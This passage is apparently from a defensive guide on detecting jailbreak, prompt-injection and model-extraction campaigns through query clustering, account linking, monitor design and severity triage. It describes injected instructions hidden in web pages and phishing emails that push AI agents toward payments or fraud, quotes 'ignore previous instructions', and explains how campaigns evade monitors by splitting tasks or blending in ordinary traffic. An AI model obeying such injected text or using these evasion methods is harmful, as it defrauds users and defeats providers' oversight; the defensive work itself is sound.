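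*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's answers as well as the similarity between queries. An attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer, so the classifier's scores depend on earlier ones in a way that they don't for a surveillance camera, which also sends hundreds of similar images. The system first finds groups of similar queries, then tests them for this dependence. Because the second step removes many false matches, the first can be less strict. The system's false-alarm rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading defence, and it found all the attacks in that comparison.

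### What carries over to text

Li and colleagues also tried Blacklight on a program that classifies film reviews. Blacklight detected three kinds of attack at the second query and flagged 0.49% of innocent reviews. This was an easy case, because the attacks change one review a few words at a time, while different people's reviews rarely share much wording.

Jailbreaks are harder to match. A user can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, so the embeddings of two versions may be far apart. Pupils using the same homework app, however, may send nearly identical messages. If their messages are closer together than two versions of a jailbreak, any distance limit loose enough to match the jailbreaks will also match the pupils' messages. Changing the limit can't fix this, although better embeddings can help.

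Image attacks also need far more queries than jailbreaks. Flagging an attack on its ninth query is early enough if the attacker needs 10,000, but it may be too late for a jailbreak that works on the fifth try. Once a jailbreak template has worked, the attacker can reuse it elsewhere.

Matching across accounts does carry over, and so does Blacklight's policy of rejecting the matching query instead of closing the account, so that a false match denies an innocent user only one answer. Testing whether queries depend on earlier answers may be the most useful idea to borrow, because a campaign's near-duplicates tend to follow refusals (see the section on baselines). A homework app sends its next message whether or not the model refused the last one, so this test would separate people from automatic templates, but not attackers from nurses whose questions the filter wrongly blocked.

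### Half a trillion pairs

Even a very accurate matching method produces false matches when it compares enough messages. A million queries form

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{11}$$

pairs. If two unrelated messages match by chance only once in a billion comparisons, there will still be about 500 false matches. Ten times as many queries would produce 100 times as many false matches, or 50,000.

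Comparing fewer messages greatly reduces the number of false matches. A service with ten million messages a day and 5,000 flags could compare only the flagged messages with one another. That makes about 12.5 million pairs, so at the same error rate a false match would appear about once in 80 days, but the service would miss every variation that the filter didn't flag. Comparing each flagged message with all ten million would find those variations too, but it would also produce about 50 false matches a day, which a second check could remove.

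Larger groups are much less likely to arise by chance. If matches were independent, a million queries would contain an average of about 0.5 trios in which one message matched the other two by chance. The chance of a trio in which all three matched one another would be less than one in a billion. Real matches aren't independent, since two messages that both resemble a third probably resemble each other, but the difference between these figures shows why the rule for forming a cluster matters. A program that joins any two matching messages may link A to B, B to C and so on until the cluster contains messages with nothing in common. Requiring a new message to match most of the existing members prevents this.

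Cluster size can rule out chance, but not an innocent template. The homework app could easily produce a cluster of 20,000 messages. The operator also needs to know how fast the cluster is growing, how many people are sending the messages and how many of them draw flags. These invented examples show how the measures work together:

| Likely explanation | Messages in three days | Senders | Growth | Share flagged |
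|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app's template | 60,000 | 8,000 | None | 0.05% |
| Harmless craze on social media | 50,000 | 40,000 | Doubling daily | 0.1% |
| One persistent user | 60 | 1 | One evening | 80% |
| Jailbreak copied from a forum | 900 | 300 | Doubling daily | 60% |

Matching adds most when there are many senders, because the persistent user's accumulated score should already have raised an alarm. The 300 senders in the last row may be strangers who read the same post or accounts that one person controls, and the text alone doesn't show which. The number of messages per sender hints at how people use a prompt. In the WildChat records discussed earlier, "Do Anything Now" appeared about four times per user and "Narotica" more than 18 times.

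A jailbreak that gets past the filter will trigger few flags, so its cluster may look like a harmless craze. To find it, the operator has to check the model's answers as well, for example by running a separate classifier on a few answers from every fast-growing cluster.

### New methods spreading among users

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a detector becomes outdated as jailbreaks spread. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent queries from WildChat. For most of the jailbreaks, they simulated the spread using archived votes from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and rated templates. Half of the simulated users were novices, who chose templates in proportion to their total votes, and half were experienced users, who chose the templates gaining votes fastest.

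A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers retrained it every week, using its own decisions as the correct labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the average share missed from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining with human labels.

The method depends on having enough hand-labelled data at the start. When the researchers labelled only one week by hand instead of a month, the detector couldn't reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than a detector that they never retrained. The JailbreakChat part of the dataset also contains only 76 different templates, each used about 40 times on average with different questions. The method's strong results therefore show that a detector can keep up with templates that circulate and gradually change,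 which is useful for recognising campaigns, but they are little evidence that it can catch a sudden new method. On two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the dataset, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers.

To detect new methods, Piet and colleagues tested what a template does instead of how it reads. Their second system starts with prompts that received harmful answers and separates each template from its question. It then inserts ten other harmful questions into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the template as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of one of the two unfamiliar attacks and 79% of the other. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a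 false-alarm rate of 1%.

That rate is too high for automatic action, but the test works well with clustering. If 900 messages share a template, the operator can test the template once and apply a positive result to the whole cluster. Templates written for a single question will fail the test even if they work, so the operator still needs to match the questions.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes Persist-3, a detector for noticing when a new attack method appears in a stream of attack prompts. In the paper, a "source" is an attack method used on a particular model, not a network address or document. Persist-3 keeps a sample of prompts from each known method and represents each prompt by the model's internal numbers. For each new prompt, it calculates roughly what share of a method's sample is at least as unusual as that prompt. If this share,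 $p$, is small, the method is a poor explanation for the prompt.

Persist-3 averages $-\ln p$ over the last ten prompts for each known method. The average should be about 1 for the method that produced the prompts, because $p$ is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $p$ were always 0.05, the average would be 3. The detector uses only the lowest average, which belongs to the known method that fits best, and raises an alarm when the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. A switch from one known method to another therefore rarely causes an alarm.

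In streams of 1,000 attack prompts that changed to an unfamiliar method halfway through, Persist-3 detected the change 45.8% of the time, and a version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it 64.8% of the time. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. The second version did better because weak evidence had time to build up, whereas Persist-3 discards evidence of an earlier method after 12 prompts. Both had trouble detecting new methods that resembled a known one.

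Adding either detector to an existing filter blocked between 7 and 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The test replayed stored prompts and assumed that stricter review would always prevent the harmful answer. After an alarm, the system also sent every later prompt in the stream for review, which would be a serious drawback if the stream included innocent users.

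The test streams contained only attacks, whereas in ordinary traffic most windows of ten messages would contain none. An operator could feed the detector only flagged messages, but then a method that the filter missed completely would never reach the detector. The approach seems best suited to new methods that fail often enough to be flagged repeatedly. It also needs the model's internal numbers, so a provider can use it on its own model, but a customer with only API access can't.

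### Following injected text to its origin

The account holder is usually the victim of a prompt injection, so the operator should group flags by the page, sender or file that carried the text, and separately by a fingerprint of the injected passage. Grouping by carrier still works if a page changes its wording at every visit. Grouping by fingerprint connects copies of a passage that appear on different sites or arrive from different addresses.

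In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described injected text on live websites, including the first case it had seen of text meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 identified 22 ways of constructing the text and found one page with 24 separate attempts. An operator measuring how widespread injections are should count that page once, not 24 times.

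The security company Forcepoint searched public websites for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten verified cases, with aims including financial fraud and API key theft. OffSeq's summary of the findings, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, interprets the use of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. That is plausible, but people also copy injections from public examples, as they do jailbreaks. A search for well-known phrases will also miss injections that use other words, so the ten cases don't show how common the practice is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google took a broader approach in the same week, using a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month.

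In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

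Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes an email campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on October 22. The emails, mostly addressed to financial controllers, contained false invoices for about $88,000 and appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company. They also carried an instruction for AI agents that a human reader couldn't see. The displayed sender's name differed from one target to the next, so grouping the emails by sender would have split the campaign. A fingerprint of the hidden instruction would connect the emails if the instruction's wording stayed the same. The operator has to compute that fingerprint from the text the model receives, because the instruction doesn't appear on the screen.

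The number of unrelated users who encountered the text shows how far a campaign has spread. Thirty flags from employees of one company may mean that somebody forwarded an email to a mailing list or that an attacker targeted the company, while thirty flags from twelve companies suggest a wider campaign. The number of people who opened the page without triggering a flag is also useful. If all 30 visitors triggered one, the text is probably a fixed part of the page. If only 30 of 30,000 did, somebody may have added the text recently in a comment, or the filter may be making an occasional mistake.

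High counts can still come from innocent pages, such as the security blog mentioned earlier. Unit 42's report opens with a note that AI systems should not follow the commands below, and a filter could easily flag the report for every reader. Checking whether a page hides the passage from human visitors is a better test than counting, since researchers want people to read their examples.

Occasionally the account holder is the attacker. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes how scripts on the company's own platform for running code contained instructions aimed at its AI detection system. In such cases, the operator should record both who uploaded the file and who or what later read it.

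## Finding accounts that act together

Suppose an attacker opens 300 accounts and sends two variations of one prohibited request from each, for 600 messages in all. If 90% of messages draw a flag and 1% succeed, as in the first worked example, the filter raises about 540 flags and the attacker has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one answer. The three-flag rule never applies, because no account draws more than two flags. An account's CUSUM score reaches at most 12.8, just below the alarm threshold of 13.8.

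Lowering the limit to two flags would not help much. The gamma model predicts that, on a service with a million weekly users, about 20,000 innocent users will get two or more flags in a week. The attacker would add about 243 accounts to that number.

The campaign is obvious once the operator pools the messages. Six hundred innocent messages would get 0.3 flags on average, so 540 flags are far more than chance would produce.

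Text matching can gather the 600 messages, but it can't show who is behind them. That takes account linking, which can also find accounts the same attacker holds but has not used yet.

### Evidence that links accounts

A shared payment card is among the strongest links, because unrelated people rarely pay with the same one. The main innocent exceptions are families and companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a group of accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, which Anthropic attributed to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. But attackers can pay to make their accounts look unrelated. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a larger network that used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses and proxies that made its traffic appear to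 come from ordinary homes.

A shared device is also strong evidence, unless it is a public one such as a library computer. Shared network addresses vary much more in their value as evidence. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) links accounts only if they use the same address within a short time. The reasoning is that a fraudster has many accounts and few addresses, whereas two ordinary customers who share an address will seldom visit at about the same time. The paper acknowledges that this method sometimes fails. A fraudster can also buy a new address for every account, though at some cost.

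Network evidence can correctly link accounts and still mislead investigators about who is using them. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Its logins came through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom had written the application. Although the link to the farm was correct, it would have been a mistake to treat all the relay's messages as one person's history.

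Sign-up records can reveal accounts created in bulk. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) analysed 26,000 registrations at a large online shop, about 10,000 of which were fraudulent. It looked for groups of accounts that shared blocks of network addresses or phone prefixes. In one group, only 14% of the possible links between accounts and address blocks existed, so a rule that required every account to share the same block would have missed it.

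Accounts that are often active at the same times may be working together. Suppose two people each use a service in 20 of the 240 ten-minute slots in a working week. If they choose their slots independently, they will overlap in 1.7 slots on average, so an overlap of 15 would be very hard to explain by chance. However, pupils in the same lesson could easily overlap that much. Timing is stronger evidence when accounts also react to the same event together. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign that it attributed to the Chinese company MiniMax, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

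Software sometimes leaves the same unusual text in many accounts' messages, names or settings. Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, reports a case in *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing*. In June, Sysdig saw attackers trying known vulnerabilities in several applications, most of them used to run AI systems. The client name that a program sends to identify itself often mentioned a hacking competition and the number of the vulnerability. Similar wording appeared in passwords, API key names and cloud session names.

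Clark thinks the attackers got past a model's guardrails by presenting the work as a competition exercise, and that the model copied this framing into the code it wrote. This is a vendor's inference, since Sysdig couldn't see the prompts, but it is plausible because a human attacker has little reason to label a password this way. The framing also caused AI tools that Sysdig used to analyse the traffic to misclassify it as harmless testing.

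Two operators that Sysdig tracks separately used an identical client name against the same application. They may have worked together or shared a tool, but Clark thinks it more likely that each prompted a model in a similar way and got the same text. If so, a model-generated string is weaker evidence of a link between accounts than one written by a person, because many unrelated people can ask the same model for the same thing.

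Shared subject matter is the weakest evidence that accounts are acting together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks ordinary, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The subject would not have revealed this pattern without that volume and repetition.

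Researchers have nonetheless tried to group requests by content alone. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give similar embeddings to different pieces of the same harmful task, even when the pieces share no obvious topic. A second, unmodified embedding model limits false matches between innocent people with similar interests. Without any account data, the system identified more than 76% of harmful goals with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. At ten million messages a day, that rate could still mean up to 20,000 false alarms daily. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when the service could not link the accounts, no monitor they tested stopped harmful tasks that had been split up without blocking too many innocent requests.

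### From shared details to groups

An operator can combine these clues in a graph, a network of points and links. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method. A program first connects each account to the details it has used, such as a card, an address or a distinctive phrase. It then links pairs of accounts according to the details they share, giving less weight to common ones. After removing the weak links, it treats any accounts that remain connected as a group, which a person then inspects.

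One standard weight for a detail is $\ln(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of accounts on the service and $n$ is the number that have the detail. These invented figures are for a service with a million accounts:

| Shared detail | Accounts that have it | Pairs it would link | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 3 | 3 | 12.7 |
| Device | 5 | 10 | 12.2 |
| Sign-up in the same hour | 600 | 179,700 | 7.4 |
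| University network address | 4,000 | 8 million | 5.5 |
| Interest in chemistry | 50,000 | 1.25 billion | 3.0 |

Without weights, the university's address would create eight million links, while the attacker's 300 accounts could form only 44,850 among themselves. If the operator links two accounts only when their total weight reaches 12, a shared card or device is enough. Two chemistry students on the university network reach only 8.5, so their accounts stay separate.

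But two students who sign up in the same hour on that network have a combined weight of 12.9, so if a lecturer tells a class of 200 to open accounts, the program will link all of them. Adding the weights is a mistake here because the two details aren't independent. The operator should instead count how many accounts have both. If 200 do, the combined weight is $\ln(1{,}000{,}000/200)$, or 8.5, and the program no longer groups the class together.

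Chains of links can also join unrelated accounts. If an attacker uses a university's VPN once, that one account may connect the whole campus to the campaign. When Pacheco and colleagues linked Twitter accounts that had used the same names at different times, one group contained 722 accounts and 181 names. A second algorithm divided it into 13 parts, which the researchers suspected were separate campaigns by the same people. As with text clusters, requiring a new account to match several existing members reduces accidental mergers.

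Operators also have to choose how to combine different kinds of evidence. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) built five networks of social media accounts, based on shared reposts, hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. It removed the weaker connections from each network and merged the results, so one strong similarity of any kind was enough to connect two accounts. This method finds campaigns whose accounts share only one trait, but the merged network also includes every false connection left in any of the five. Requiring two independent kinds of evidence is safer when deciding whether to close accounts.

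### Offices, campuses and mobile networks

A group of innocent people can draw many flags simply because it is large. If 4,000 people at the university each send 200 messages a week and the filter flags 0.05% of them, the campus will draw 400 flags, not far from the attacker's 540. A three-flag limit on the group would close every account at the university on Monday morning. The flag rates differ far more than the counts, because the campus sent 800,000 messages and the attacker sent 600. Groups therefore need baselines for the same reason that users do.

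Mobile and home internet providers can create much larger false groups, because many of them put customers behind shared addresses now that older-style internet addresses have run out. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of people, who usually don't know they share it. VPNs and proxies have the same effect, although their users generally chose them.

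Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from these provider-shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's systems classed an average of 7% of requests from the shared addresses as automated, compared with 13.1% from the others. Address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so an operator that links accounts by address will make more mistakes about users there.

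Cloudflare trained a classifier to recognise shared IP addresses that was right about 98% of the time on test data. It relies mainly on variety in the traffic, because thousands of independent people use many kinds of software and visit unrelated sites, while one person's machines tend to resemble one another even when they send a lot of traffic. A model operator could look for similar variety in its own logs and give little weight to any address that appears to be shared.

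### Networks that providers have found

The best-documented account networks belong to companies accused of copying models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a normal technique, but most providers forbid competitors to use it on their models without permission. Researchers often call the unauthorised version model extraction.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the campaigns to them using network addresses, technical details of the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. One commercial proxy network ran more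 than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

The networks in the September report differ widely in how much traffic each account sent. Anthropic attributed the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges in three months, to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At its peak, this network sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 800 a day per account, which a limit on each account's volume should catch. Moonshot, by contrast, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six a day per account, too few for any sensible volume limit to have stopped it.

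Every request in the Alibaba campaign also contained a fixed instruction for the model to write out its reasoning. Shared text like this lets an operator connect accounts whose cards and addresses all differ.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi, so correctly linking an account to a proxy network wasn't enough to identify the customer behind a given request. Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one by one.

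Attackers who reuse accounts give the operator more evidence. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) studied manipulated product reviews, among other data, and found that accounts can become distinguishable when they take part in repeated campaigns. The method may fail for accounts that an attacker uses once and discards.

One episode in the September report closely resembles a jailbreak campaign. A developer that Anthropic did not name sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to make the model reveal its reasoning. The model rejected most of them, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger operation. An operator that had linked the rejected requests during the testing could have intervened before the larger operation began.

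The US government has made similar accusations. In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection and to jailbreak models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA released a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). These accusations support Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the AI companies.

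Cases like these can't show how many networks went unnoticed. Measuring that requires a test in which the researcher knows which accounts are working together.

### Fifty colluding accounts in real chat logs

The best measurements come from *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026). The study assumes that the attacker has removed every useful trace from the payment, device and network data, so the provider can see only what each account asked.

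The innocent traffic came from the WildChat conversations. Khilar treated each network address as an account and designed the monitor on about a million messages from 56 weeks. In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced innocent ones. Each colluder sent as many queries as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 a week. Khilar then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in the design.

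The monitor first converts every query into an embedding and summarises what each account asked about during the week. It compares this with normal traffic from the previous four weeks and subtracts any change common to everyone. The result for account $a$ is a list of numbers, $y_a$, that describes how its interests differ from normal. The most robust version of the monitor then compares every pair of accounts:

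$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert} \quad \text{for } a \ne b, \qquad R_{aa} = 0.$$

This is the cosine similarity from the previous section, applied to differences from normal. It is high when two accounts depart from normal in the same direction, regardless of how far. Setting $R_{aa}$ to zero excludes each account's similarity to itself. One person who asks only about chemistry could otherwise dominate the result. A standard matrix calculation then finds the group of accounts whose departures are most similar. The monitor gives this group a high score if its queries concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies.

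Khilar set the alarm level from the scores of whole past weeks. Shuffling accounts or queries at random to see what scores arise by chance would break up real groups, such as a class with the same homework. The resulting threshold would be too low, and the class would set off the alarm every time it had an assignment. A threshold set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign, when the target was 1%.

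On the 17 later weeks, three versions of the monitor caught plain campaigns in 86%, 97% and 100% of tests, with false alarms in about 2%. These campaigns consisted of questions from a collection of maths problems. In the development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of them.

The table compares the most robust version with one that also takes into account how far each account has moved from normal:

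| What the accounts sent | Alarms, direction and distance | Alarms, direction only |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Maths problems, 50 colluders | 86% | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary requests, 50 colluders | 0% | 57% |
| Ordinary requests chosen at random, 50 colluders | 0% | 0% |
| An innocent maths test run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |

The last row is the most troubling, because a customer who tests a model on a standard set of questions from several accounts looks exactly like somebody copying the model. The monitor detects groups that move to an unusual subject together, but it has no information about why.

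### The most coordinated innocent group

Khilar attributes these results to a "benign-coordination barrier". Innocent people also act together, because they follow trends, share templates and have the same deadlines, so the monitor always finds some group whose members act more alike than the rest. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most coordinated innocent group that week.

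A simple limit follows. Suppose that an innocent group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and that the operator accepts alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks without a campaign. Since the monitor can't tell the two groups apart, it must raise an alarm equally often for both, so

$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no monitor that uses only queries can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time. This limit also changes over time, since coordination among innocent users, by Khilar's measure, roughly doubled between the development weeks and the later ones.

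The most serious negative result came when Khilar lowered the colluders' share of accounts from between 14% and 50% in the main tests to 2.5% or less. At that level, no version of the monitor combined a usable false-alarm rate with useful detection. On a service with 100,000 accounts, fifty colluders would make up only 0.05% of them.

When Khilar scored the true set of colluders in larger simulated populations, the set still exceeded the threshold, but the monitor was picking the wrong accounts. Outside evidence can help find the right ones. Given 30% of the colluders, a search for the accounts most similar to them recovered 96% to 100% of the full set. This is a best case, because Khilar supplied the size of the campaign and set the thresholds knowing the answers. But it suggests that an operator with a few good links from payment data could find many of the remaining accounts through their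 messages.

Campaigns could evade detection, but doing so made the data they collected less useful for training. Mixing in ordinary requests defeated two of the three versions, while the most robust one still caught between 50% and 96% of these campaigns, depending on the set-up. In a separate test, Khilar trained a small model on the data each campaign had collected. Data from campaigns that escaped every version improved the model at most 42% as much as data from a plain campaign. This estimate comes from one small model and one maths benchmark, so it may not apply to other skills.

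A campaign that grew slowly was harder to detect, as it is with any rolling baseline. The most robust version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%. It may be impossible for any such monitor to detect a company that forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing, because the queries really do come from ordinary users. Khilar didn't simulate that case.

Khilar also simulated a more active test, in which the provider slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether other accounts take over its work. This exposed campaigns that reassigned work to accounts outside the group. But the test takes twelve weeks, and an innocent team with a shared task queue also set it off in 82% to 98% of runs.

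### What carries over to jailbreaks

Khilar's detection rates for extraction can't serve as estimates for jailbreak campaigns. Someone copying a model may send thousands of requests that any customer could make, so the provider has little to examine except their subjects, while a jailbreak campaign usually draws flags and refusals. Timing also matters differently. Extraction becomes valuable only as answers accumulate, so an alarm at the end of the week still prevents most of the loss, but a jailbreaker may need just one answer.

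Searching only flagged accounts can make the scale problem much smaller. In the example at the start of this section, the attacker's 300 accounts are 0.03% of a million. About 67,000 innocent users would draw at least one flag that week, so the attacker's share of flagged accounts is about 0.4%. If 2% of those innocent users were flagged for the same dangerous subject as the attacker, about 1,340 would remain, and the attacker's accounts would make up 18% of those flagged for that subject. Khilar's monitor worked in this range, although Khilar did not test it on flagged messages.

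The same barrier applies here, because viral jailbreaks also make unrelated users look coordinated. The operator has to set its alarm threshold using data from whole past weeks that include viral jailbreaks, rather than from a calculation that treats users as independent.

Innocent testing can also look like a coordinated campaign. Companies that build products on a model often check its guardrails by sending it a public collection of jailbreaks, sometimes from several accounts. Those accounts will share wording, timing, subject and a very high flag rate, and probably a payment method and an office address. Better methods of linking accounts will only make the group look more suspicious. To recognise it as a test, the operator needs information from outside the traffic, such as a customer's notice that testing is planned.

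## Deciding what a pattern means and how to respond

Text matching and account linking can show that several hundred attempts belong together, but the operator still has to work out who sent them and why. The operator starts with triage, a quick first sorting of alarms that determines which cases a person reads, how soon, and what happens to the accounts in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a longer investigation. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent.

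An operator should first check whether any attempt succeeded and whether the activity is still going on. A jailbreak that is working now is more urgent than one that failed last week. If a reviewer needs an hour to read the messages, the operator can hold the account's answers for an extra check until then, with little harm to anyone.

### Innocent patterns that resemble a campaign

| Who is behind it | Why it looks like a campaign | Evidence that it is innocent |
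|---|---|---|
| A company testing its own product | Hundreds of known jailbreaks in an afternoon, often from several accounts | The customer's administrator confirms the test, and the prompts cover many subjects |
| A safety researcher | Inventive attempts that continue after refusals | The researcher belongs to a bounty or access programme and reports what works |
| A user rewording a wrongly refused request | Near-copies, each sent after a refusal | The rules allowed the original request, and the user returns to ordinary work after getting an answer |
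| Thousands of people trying a viral prompt | The same text from many accounts, with a high flag rate | The text is in a public post, and most people try it once or twice on unrelated questions |

To check whether a test is authorised, the operator can ask the customer's administrator which accounts and dates it covers. An authorised account can still be misused. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists stolen accounts of trusted users, and trusted users who exceed their approved scope, among the threats the company plans for. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked API keys, especially those of organisations it has exempted from its filters, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

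The variety of a user's aims is also evidence of their purpose. Suppose two accounts each send 200 flagged prompts. One covers 14 kinds of harm, with 10 to 20 prompts on each, while the other sends 180 prompts about a single toxin. The first user is probably working through a test set, and the second probably wants an answer. But variety doesn't prove that a tester is harmless, because a person developing a jailbreak to sell would also try it on many subjects.

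What people do after they get past a guardrail is often better evidence of their intent. Anthropic expects that a person without specialist training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a chemical or biological weapon, and OpenAI assumes that such a person would need repeated help with problems along the way. Somebody with this aim will come back with follow-up questions, perhaps about a step that went wrong. A tester will record the result and move on to the next prompt, and a nurse will stop asking once the question is answered.

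A public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier filter suggests that an operator that misses the first successful jailbreak can still have many later attempts to notice. Of the 339 participants who got past the filter on the first of eight chemical weapons questions, only four got past it on all eight. After succeeding on seven questions, those four needed at least three more hours for the last one.

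This evidence arrives only after the model has already disclosed something. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards protect less well against threats for which a few answers are enough. For those threats, an operator can't safely wait to see what the user does next.

Reviewers should also look at what kind of request drew each flag. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

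- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw)
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems
- benign use, such as debugging.

The filter is meant to stop all prohibited and high-risk requests, but it also stops a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Twenty flags for ransomware are therefore much stronger evidence than twenty for scanning. Malware reverse engineering, or taking malicious software apart to see how it works, is on the benign list, so a user who rewords such a request six times has probably found a fault in the filter.

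When a prompt goes viral, it makes more sense to fix the filter than to close the accounts of, say, 300 people who tried it once, because closing them would not stop the next 300. The operator can then look for the few who used the prompt repeatedly on one dangerous subject.

### Ranking what a campaign has found

If a campaign has produced a working jailbreak, the operator needs to know how much it helps an attacker. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for this purpose. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

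The level depends on four axes. The forum jailbreak from the earlier table of message clusters, which 300 people sent 900 times in three days, illustrates them. Suppose reviewers test it and find that it makes the model write working exploits for recently published flaws in web software.

| Axis | What it measures | Score for the forum jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Moderate: it saves a specialist several hours, but public tools do part of the work |
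| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or kinds of target the technique works on | High: it works on several kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes | High: the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Full score: it is on a public forum |

The scores on the four axes add up to a provisional level. With one moderate score and three high ones, High (CJS-3) is a reasonable estimate, but a real assessment would use Anthropic's numerical rubric for each axis.

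Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another. The ban on lowering the level prevents a company from downgrading an embarrassing discovery, but it also means nobody can correct the level when the rubric overstates the danger.

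A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same discovery today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The jailbreak in the forum example would also rate zero, despite the 900 messages, if attackers could already download all the exploits.

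A campaign's severity level doesn't depend on its size or the sender's intent. A bounty hunter may find a critical jailbreak even when a would-be poisoner finds nothing. The operator should therefore use the severity of the jailbreak to decide how urgently to fix the filter, and the evidence about the sender to decide what to do with the account.

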